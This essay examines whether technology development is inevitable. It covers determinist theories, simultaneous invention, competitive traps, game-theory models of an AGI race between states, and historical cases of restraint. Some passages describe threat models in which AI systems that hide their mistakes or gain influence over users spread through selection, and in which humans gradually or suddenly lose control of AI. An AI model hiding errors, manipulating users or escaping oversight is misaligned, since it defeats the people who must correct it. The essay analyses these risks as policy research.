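The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest account. He wrote about technique, which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*. A filing system or an advertising campaign can be technique as much as a machine can. Ellul's *The Technological Society* ascribes several traits to modern technique, including automatism and self-augmentation. Automatism means that once people can tell which method is most efficient, they adopt it, and nobody really chooses. Self-augmentation means that each advance creates problems and tools that lead to the next, so technique grows without anyone directing it.

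But the most efficient method often depends on where people are and what they want. Hughes describes how Robert Fulton took the kind of steamboat that had succeeded on the Hudson, with a deep, narrow hull and an efficient engine, and tried to run it on the Mississippi. By 1818 local builders had beaten him with wide, shallow boats. Their engines wasted fuel, but wood was cheap, and the engines were lighter and worked better with muddy water. Ellul could reply that these builders were also choosing the most efficient boat for their conditions. That may be true, but people can change some conditions, such as laws, taxes and subsidies.

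In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued more narrowly that the technology of production follows one main sequence, so a society must master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps far ahead of what already exists, and that scientists can roughly predict what will be possible in 25 or even 50 years. He explained the sequence partly by the slow growth of knowledge and partly by the limits of what industry could make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in the first century, but a useful steam engine also needed large iron cylinders that fitted their pistons closely, and James Watt still struggled to get them some 1,700 years later.

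Heilbroner admitted that this was far from proof and that he knew of no empirical studies of the question. His sequence applies only to societies that want to develop such technology. He also thought technology seems to run by itself mainly in one period of history, when markets and science have accelerated it and the means of public control are still rudimentary. If he was right, people lack control because they have not yet built the institutions to exercise it.

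Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the idea that technology has escaped human control, but does not treat this as a law of nature. Winner describes technological drift, in which many people pursue sensible aims and together produce a result that nobody intended. He also describes reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a government might build missile factories to meet a threat, then look for other threats to keep the factories busy.

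Hughes studied the spread of electric power. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he held that social pressures shape the course of technology along with what is technically possible. But he also thought that large systems gain momentum. They become harder to redirect as they grow, because companies invest in them, engineers train for them and towns come to depend on them. The Minuteman programme, which continued after the missile gap had vanished, fits this description. In an interview with American Heritage, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes says that technology makes few radical swerves, but he also describes how the British held back large electrical systems for many years.

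From 1882 Britain's Parliament passed laws that kept electricity supply within local boundaries in order to protect local government. Greater London ended up with 65 utilities and 49 different types of supply system, while a single system served Chicago. London's electricity was expensive, and Londoners used relatively little. Parliament changed course in 1926, and within about a decade Britain had a national grid. Politics had changed the form of Britain's electricity supply and delayed large systems by decades, but it had not prevented them permanently.

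### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *Superintelligence*, is that if efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture covers capabilities, such as destroying a city with one bomb, but not particular machines, such as the Minuteman, which was only one of many ways to deliver the bomb. Because it does not specify when or in what order people will obtain these capabilities, Bostrom can hold it and still recommend differential technological development.

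The path of technology might not be fixed even if research continues. Some capabilities may be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach, or people might continue most research but permanently refuse to pursue one branch of it.

The conjecture also applies only if development does not stop. A world government might halt development, or a catastrophe might end civilisation, so the conjecture does not imply that humanity will ever build superintelligence. The conjecture could still have been true if a nuclear war in 1962 had destroyed industrial society for good.

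### Inventions that depend on earlier ones

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make the much bolder claim that AI will inevitably replace human labour. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. It argues that inventions depend on earlier ones, that independent inventors often arrive at the same thing, that isolated societies converge on the same technologies, and that nobody can forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages. It concludes that the only real choice is whether to hasten the replacement of human labour or wait for others to do it.

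They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks they need talented people to believe that automation is inevitable so that those people will help build it. He has an interest too, because his company is developing a rival kind of AI meant to help people stay useful at work. These interests are a good reason to check the examples, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

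Inventions depend on earlier ones: nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. But this dependence determines only the earliest date an invention can arrive, and it leaves much of the order open. Ten inventions that all depend on one discovery, but not on each other, could arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders.

Barnett and colleagues therefore also need to show that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. They estimate from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Other inventions took far longer. In 1816 the French doctor René Laennec made the first stethoscope by rolling up a sheet of paper, which doctors could have done centuries earlier. The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that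 nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but dentists and surgeons began using anaesthetic gases only in the 1840s. Drago mentions a geared machine for tracking the heavens that Greek craftsmen built in the second century BC. Nobody seems to have built anything as complex again until the fourteenth century.

These examples are hand-picked, as the GPT-4 example was, and some delays have hidden causes, as with Hero's steam device. But lists of famous successes are biased in the other direction. According to *Time for a Change*, a study of how innovations spread, people ignore the overwhelming majority of inventions. Leaving these out makes the path of technology look more orderly than it was.

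Long delays are probably rarer now, because far more people are looking for inventions and governments watch closely for military uses. Once physicists understood fusion, a delay of centuries before the hydrogen bomb was unlikely. But a delay of a few years was possible, and York's alternatives involve only about that much.

### Simultaneous discovery

Barnett and colleagues give examples of simultaneous invention. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminium in 1886. In 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, although some writers suspect that Bell's side saw Gray's design at the patent office.

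In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, studied 264 such "multiples" and argued in 1961 that they are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. A list of multiples does not show what share of all discoveries were multiples. The economist Jacob Schmookler also objected that Ogburn and Thomas counted different inventions as duplicates because they were of the same general type. For example, they listed the steamboat as one invention with several inventors, including Fulton, though steamboats differed a great deal. Many multiples were also not very simultaneous, and roughly a third of those in Merton's collection were spread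 over ten years or more.

Merton's answer to the discoveries that only one person made was that he thought rivals would have made many of them too if they had not read the published result and given up. This surely happens, but if it is used to explain every discovery made by only one person, no list of discoveries could count as evidence against his view.

Chance alone can also produce many multiples. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one and 264 have two or more. So about 42 per cent of the apples reached are "multiples", although nobody had to reach for any particular apple. If the men kept trying at random, the chance that a given apple was still untouched after ten rounds would be about 1 in 22,000. This supports Bostrom's conjecture, because someone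 eventually reaches almost every apple, but it doesn't support a fixed order, because chance decides which apples are reached first.

Simultaneous discoveries show that individual inventors are usually replaceable. Suppose that twenty teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of making some invention. The average wait is about 1.6 years. If one team gives up, the average wait grows by less than three weeks. But if all twenty lose most of their funding, and each team's chance drops to 1 per cent, the average wait grows to about 5.5 years. Simultaneous discovery is a good explanation of why a single scientist such as Rotblat could not slow the bomb, but it is weak evidence about what governments could do together, especially if they fund most of the teams.

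The nuclear race fits this pattern. Early in 1939, physicists in Paris and New York found within weeks of each other that splitting uranium releases the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Szilard asked the French team not to publish, but they refused. The principle became public, yet six years later only one country had the bomb, because only one had paid for the factories. American designers found the principle of the hydrogen bomb in 1951, and Soviet designers found it in 1954. Three years is a long time in an arms race, even though discoveries that far apart usually count as a multiple discovery.

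### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish still both had irrigated farming, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The wheel, which they include among the things that separate civilisations invented, is a poor example. People in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures, perhaps as toys, so they understood the principle, but they did not use wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have used handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but put loads on their backs. The llamas don't help his argument much, because they lived in the Andes, thousands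 of kilometres from the people who made the wheeled figures, and there is no good evidence that the idea of the wheel travelled between the two regions. His point about handcarts is better, although Europeans were also slow to adopt them. They had used wheels for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common around the thirteenth century.

Writing appeared independently in the Americas, but more than 2,000 years later than in Mesopotamia. The Incas governed a large empire without it, keeping their records on knotted cords. The order also varied. People in Mexico and Central America used a zero centuries before most Europeans did, yet they never smelted iron. Isolated societies in several parts of the world converged on farming, cities and states, which is evidence that some solutions are much better than others. But it doesn't support the claim that humanity will develop technologies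 in roughly the same order. And since the timing could differ by 2,000 years, we can learn little from this convergence about whether a race could have run ten years later.

Barnett and colleagues compare this convergence to biological evolution, in which vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Zimmerman (2026), writing in *Palladium*, recalls that the biologist Jerry Coyne objected to a similar comparison by the writer Kevin Kelly on the grounds that real evolution depends heavily on chance. The two kinds of eye also differ, since vertebrate nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while octopus eyes have no blind spot. Designs that do the same job can fail in different ways, so which one people build may matter a great deal when the technology is dangerous.

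### Advantages too great to give up

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that countries have restricted some technologies. But they say nuclear power was easy to restrict because other fuels could replace it, and that human cloning would take many decades to bring any competitive advantage. They think a better test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to stop their spread. They also mention the American attempt in the 1990s to control strong encryption, which collapsed within five years, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded.

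They argue that a country that refuses such a technology will fall behind competitors that adopt it. This may well be the strongest part of their case, but it depends on rivalry between countries rather than on the technology itself. If every country could trust the others to refrain, the technology would be just as possible and its advantages just as large, but the pressure to build it would be much weaker.

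Their examples also don't distinguish inventing a technology from stopping its spread. Encryption software costs almost nothing to copy, and the British machines already existed when smugglers took the designs abroad. Neither case resembles a project that needs rare materials and thousands of workers, such as the first atomic bomb. AI may resemble both, since training the most advanced systems takes huge data centres but anyone with the file can copy a finished system.

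### Can the claim be tested?

Drago argues that no possible evidence could count against the determinists' claim. If a society adopts a technology, the determinist can take this as confirmation that the technology's advantages were decisive. If the society doesn't adopt it, the determinist can say that the advantages weren't decisive or that not enough time has passed.

One version of the argument says that humanity will eventually develop a particular technology, without saying when. Waiting can't refute this claim, but it can still be well supported. Waiting also can't refute the claim that a particular living person will eventually die, which is obviously true. The problem with an undated claim is that it gives little guidance about what will happen in the next twenty years.

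The claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order and soon after they become possible is easy to test, and as a general rule it is false. A fair test of the claim about overwhelming advantages is also possible, but someone would have to measure the advantages before knowing what happened. For example, a historian could list the weapons that military planners called decisive at the time and count how many their governments gave up. Barnett and colleagues don't attempt this. They explain the case of cloning by saying that a generation is too short a trial, but don't say how long would be enough.

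Belief in inevitability may also be self-fulfilling. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warns that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, nobody will bother to resist it, and it will probably become so. This is a real danger, but only for trends that people could have changed, and the warning alone doesn't establish which those are.

### If the destination is fixed

Even if full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should hasten it. Barnett and colleagues accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and they could hardly hope to speed up automation if its date were fixed. If they can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back. They want automation sooner because they expect it to bring great wealth and cures for disease, which may be a good reason but has nothing to do with inevitability. Drago quotes an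 earlier article in which Barnett guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance that wages would crash below subsistence level within twenty years, though people might then live on investments or government support.

Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* accepts much of the determinism but reaches the opposite conclusion. Keller thinks that how a society produces things largely determines how it treats its people. Governments now have a reason to look after their citizens because they depend on their citizens' work. If AI did the work, that reason would disappear, so Keller expects a fixed path to end badly unless people prepare. Keller does not want the United States to stop alone and worries about people who would die without new technology. But Keller argues that going faster leaves less time to adapt and increases every risk of the transition.

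Keller also shows how much the route can matter even when the end is the same. On this view, Britain was bound to lose its empire eventually. Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that drove millions from their homes and killed hundreds of thousands.

Another critic of the Mechanize essay argued that a few people at a few moments often determine the course of history, and gave Petrov and Arkhipov as examples. The popular versions of both stories are doubtful, and neither man decided which weapons anyone would invent. But if one decision in a crisis can prevent a war that would end civilisation, it can also affect which technologies humanity ever develops. At best, then, those technologies are fixed only if civilisation survives.

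Survival can therefore depend on when, in what order and under what conditions technologies arrive, even if all of them are certain to arrive. In the earlier example, the world ends up with both the virus-design tool and the vaccine platform in either order, but it is much safer in the meantime if the platform comes first. Someone who thinks both inventions are inevitable should still care very much about which one people fund now.

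A fixed destination would rule out only the option of never building a technology. For many technologies this would matter little, because people could survive them with the right defences and enough preparation. It would matter most for a technology that no defence or precaution could ever make safe. If someone were certain to build one eventually, a delay would give people more years to live but would not improve humanity's long-run chance of survival.

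## The argument that competition leaves no choice

Rivalry could leave nobody in control of a race, even if technology follows no path of its own and every government, company and scientist is free to refuse a dangerous technology. Those who refuse lose money, territory or influence to those who don't, so after a while most of the people still making decisions are those who did not refuse.

### Dafoe's mechanism

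The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He noted that scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's views, and he tried to sort those views out. Some concern autonomy, the idea that nobody chooses technology's direction, and others concern its effects on society. People can hold either kind of claim strongly or weakly, and at different scales. Dafoe thinks observers working at different scales can reach different conclusions and both be right. A historian who follows one laboratory for a year will see quarrels, accidents and personal ambitions, while someone who compares continents over five centuries will see that almost every state ended up with guns, railways and electricity.

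He calls his explanation of the larger pattern "military-economic adaptationism." States compete for wealth and military power. Those that adopt more effective technologies, and the institutions needed to use them, tend to grow richer and win wars. The others copy them or risk conquest. Competition therefore keeps societies close to certain paths, even if nobody planned them and many people dislike them.

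This mechanism works only if the technology brings a large economic or military advantage that rivals can use against those who refrain. It also takes time. It explains well why no great power still fights with bows, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular weapon had to arrive in 1952 or could have come in 1956 instead.

The argument that competition leaves no choice has some statistical support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found, using two centuries of data, that states adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among them. They think leaders promote new technology because they fear attack or coercion. This is evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but also that the pressure varies. If a less competitive world adopts technology more slowly, anyone who can make the world less competitive has some control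 over the pace. The study also looks at states adopting technologies that mostly came from abroad, and adoption may be harder to resist than inventing something new.

### Competitive traps

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known popular account of such pressures in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any money. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, they each earn $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. If they all switch off their filters, they all earn nothing again.

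This is a competitive trap, in which competition drives each party to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off. Alexander thinks four things have kept such traps from destroying everything people value. Competitors sometimes have resources to spare, physical limits stop them from going further, they have to please customers or voters, and they can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three, though it may help with coordination.

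Bostrom took the argument further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If minds could copy themselves, those that devoted no time or effort to music, humour or leisure might multiply faster than those that did, until nothing worth having was left. He thought the only lasting way to prevent this was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

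This argument is hard to answer when applied to millions of years, because without a singleton some new competitor might always appear. But most traps can be escaped with much less. The fish farmers could keep running their farms separately under a rule that fined anyone $300 a month for switching off a filter. States in an arms race may likewise need only an enforceable agreement about one weapon, which would be far less dangerous than a world government if the wrong people controlled it.

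### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since developers try many designs, build new systems from old ones and copy the most successful. If a system that hides its mistakes or gains influence over its users brings in more money, companies will make more systems like it, even if nobody wanted that trait.

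Selection doesn't have to favour selfishness, however. Dogs are mostly friendly because people chose which ones to breed. Buyers and regulators could select safe AI systems in the same way, but only if they can distinguish them from systems that merely look safe, which would otherwise spread just as well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without any sudden advance or hostile AI. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to follow. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies then has less reason to listen to voters. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, but together the steps could permanently remove human influence.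 Keller had the same worry about governments. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing this would take international coordination, extensive regulation and fundamental research.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts of this kind assume that technology will advance without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could cause a political crisis while people could still vote and strike, and the crisis could slow AI down. But people may not object to any single step strongly enough to stop it.

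### When competition really leaves no choice

Competitors' freedom depends partly on how quickly the losers disappear. Suppose that careful and careless companies each start with half of an industry, and that the careless ones grow by 5 per cent a year relative to the careful ones. The careful companies still have 38 per cent of the industry after ten years and 8 per cent after fifty. If the relative growth is 50 per cent a year, they have less than 2 per cent after ten years. Governments have plenty of time to help the careful companies in the first case and very little in the second.

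States usually disappear much more slowly than companies. Since 1945, states have rarely conquered a whole country and kept it, although North Vietnam did so in 1975. A state that falls behind may lose influence without ceasing to exist. This weakens the comparison with natural selection, but fear can have much the same effect, because a government that believes it would not survive falling behind will act as if that were true.

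Survivors may also have slack, meaning more resources than they need to stay in business. A company with a profit margin of 30 per cent can spend a tenth of its revenue on precautions and still make money, while one with a margin of 3 per cent can't. But the richer company may use its slack to go faster instead.

Restraint is also more likely to be rewarded when others can see it. An airline that maintains its aircraft properly can win business if customers can tell, but otherwise the maintenance only adds to its costs. Similarly, a government that can show it has stopped a weapons programme gives its rival a reason to stop, but it gets nothing in return if it stops in secret.

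### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making their own. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin claimed that by the end of the century Japan had more guns than any European country. The Tokugawa family then won control of Japan and defeated its last serious rivals in 1615. According to Perrin, the new government licensed gun-making centrally, ordered fewer and fewer guns, and let the warriors return to their swords. He attributed the decline partly to the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a farmer kill a nobleman, and presented it as proof that people can turn back from a technology.

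Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. The government used guns against rebels in 1637 and 1638, and samurai continued to study gunnery. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes farmers keeping large numbers of guns, mainly to protect their crops from wild animals. Japan kept its guns, but its rulers controlled who could make and own them, the army had little use for them, and gunsmiths made few improvements. Peace explains most of this, with no need to assume that the Japanese were especially devoted to the sword.

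On either account, Japan fits Dafoe's mechanism well. The Tokugawa government worked like a singleton within Japan, preventing the lords from fighting each other, and no foreign power seriously threatened to invade. Military technology stagnated for about two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government and the lords hurried to buy rifles and cast cannon, and by 1868 they were using modern weapons in a civil war.

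Restraint therefore ended once competition returned, but it had lasted far longer than anyone would need to prepare for a dangerous technology. Japan also survived being behind and had time to catch up, and it defeated Russia in 1905. A country might not get that time if a rival's lead in a new technology became decisive within months.

### Two games

The claim that competition leaves no choice often rests on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. But a small change in the payoffs can produce an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

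Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 3 | 2 |
| Race, second game | 5 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back pays 4*p* on average in both games. In the first game, racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back should do the same, but one that is only 60 per cent sure should race. In the second game, racing pays 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any possible *p*, so a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back.

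In both games, the two states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Trusting each other is enough to achieve restraint in the first game, but in the second they also have to change the payoffs.

### What decides which game it is

A penalty can turn the second game into the first. If other countries impose sanctions that take 2 points from a country that races alone, that country gets 3 points instead of 5.

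Verification can have the same effect. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a lone racer early enough for its rival to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. Racing alone then gives 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, and a state that holds back alone gets 1 on average instead of 0. Restraint is now best when *p* is above two-thirds. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, *p* only has to be above 22 per cent. Imperfect verification can therefore be enough, provided it is quick enough for the other side to respond.

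States can also punish cheating in a repeated game. Suppose they play the second game every year, and any cheating leads to racing from then on. A cheat gets 5 once and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 4 every year. Restraint is then stable if the game has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing each year. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that AGI may end the game. In their model, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the steady returns from ordinary progress still matter. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer, when restraint may be most valuable.

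The prize matters as much as the enforcement. In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot model, the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that shows restraint while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, and acceleration by either imposes a cost *c* on both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game when *c* is larger. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, the left side is 2. The countries are trapped if they think the shared danger costs them 1, but not if they think it costs them 3. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that existential risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

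*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, makes the same point in terms of the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If winning has value *W* and disaster does harm *D*, a state whose rival holds back should also hold back when this chance is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is only as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The title is too strong, since the essay's own model gives a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold. One commenter noted that a leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age might value winning very highly. The essay's author replied that government leaders probably don't consider life extension in these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

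In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the range for an assurance game can be wide. Suppose two states are exactly level, the winner takes everything and the stronger side usually wins. By their formulas, the states are then in an assurance game if catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. Below that range, both race. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, the range runs from about 0.8 to 5.9. A government that exaggerates the prize can therefore conclude that both states will race when they are actually in an assurance game.

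### The security dilemma and talk of a race

States can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. When those states respond in kind, the first is no safer than before. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and mildest when both conditions were reversed. Fortresses, for example, frighten neighbours less than tanks do.

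AI seems to fall near the bad end of this scale. The same system may find weaknesses in a country's own software for engineers to repair, or in an enemy's for spies to exploit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one. Such talk discourages governments from discussing the risks carefully and gives others a reason to start racing. A race itself adds pressure to neglect safety and raises the risk of conflict, and if somebody wins, power may become dangerously concentrated. They recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

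In the first game, a speech that lowers a rival's confidence from 80 to 60 per cent changes its best choice from restraint to racing, even though the technology is the same. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so such a proposal could help to create the rival it is meant to defeat. But more careful language would not help much in the second game, and it could be dangerous if the rival really was racing in secret.

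### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. For the sake of argument, they start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

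If the system's first owner could defeat any other country, including a nuclear power, its rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Good security would protect the project's lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack, because they could not keep up by stealing the system.

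A state that avoided war would then have to control a system stronger than any army. Katzke and Futerman also think that only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Rapid progress would leave little time to make the system safe. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge could use the system against their fellow citizens, so an American project to protect democracy might end democracy in the United States.

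They conclude that the states are in an assurance game. On the reading that fits their argument, their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for lone restraint. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence to do so.

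Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth models discussed earlier, argued in 2024 that such an agreement would be extremely unstable because a country could break out of it too easily, and a few months' delay could leave its rival permanently behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but for people who fear AGI, building it is the same as using it. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeded.

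These objections make trust harder. If the payoff for lone restraint were −20 instead of 0 in Katzke and Futerman's example, a state would have to be 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. Katzke and Futerman say that the trust needed falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing, but this is true only if lone restraint does not become much worse at the same time. The objections still don't show that the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger of losing does not make racing more attractive against a rival that is holding back.

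Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, since the project would need the largest data centres. This matters because inspections that reveal too much about a country's armed forces can leave that country worse off than an arms race would. They expect arms control over AI in general to fail for this reason. But companies also use the largest data centres for commercial systems, and a civilian system might become dangerous without anyone starting a separate project. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

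They are less convincing when they suggest that it could be enough for both sides to show that they are reliably rational. In an assurance game, racing is also a rational response to a rival that races. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. A perfectly rational China with the same fears about America would do the same, so proof that both governments were rational would not stop them. Inspections would change the American decision if they brought the 20 per cent below 10.

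A government's choices also depend on domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration has to win elections every four years, which may reward policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A president might prefer mutual restraint and still choose to race because an opponent would call restraint weakness.

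## Technologies that were delayed, limited or given up

The models of rivalry show how restraint could fail but not how often it does, so people on both sides turn to history. Those who doubt that anyone can hold back a powerful technology cite nuclear weapons, and those who think it possible cite human cloning.

### Two surveys of restraint

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then study the promising ones. They had completed three studies by October 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them with rough estimates of the value given up.

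| Technology | Who held back | Value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for covid-19 |

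These figures mostly describe what society lost, but the strength of a temptation depends on what the decision-maker could have gained. A company that finished its covid vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

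Geoengineering is the most persuasive of the three examples. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring a large country at least tens of billions in benefits, so one country could profit from acting alone. No country has done so, partly because nobody has shown that spraying is safe. Its safety remains unproven partly because scientists and campaigners oppose the experiments. But restraint that depends on scientific opinion can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on such research in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

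*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers far more cases in less detail and groups them by cause. In England, for example, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In online comments, Maas describes a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, each rated for how strong the restraint was and how well the lesson would transfer to advanced AI. He calls the ratings subjective and says many of the cases need further analysis.

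Some of the essay's examples of technologies that were delayed, limited or given up are clearly weak. It includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, which was actually a system of controls. It says that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the United States because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. It also counts Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built the bomb, but it is hard to see what use a government would have had for it.

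Neither survey is a random sample, so we can't use them to calculate how often restraint works. It is more useful to look closely at a few cases to see why people held back and what happened next.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning an experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. He intended to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in some animals, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

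In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) calls the letter a first in the history of science.

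No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. Individual scientists had good reason to continue, because the field was new and the first discoveries would make careers, and nobody inspected their laboratories. But only a few groups could do the work, their leaders mostly knew each other, and anyone who wanted credit for a discovery had to publish it.

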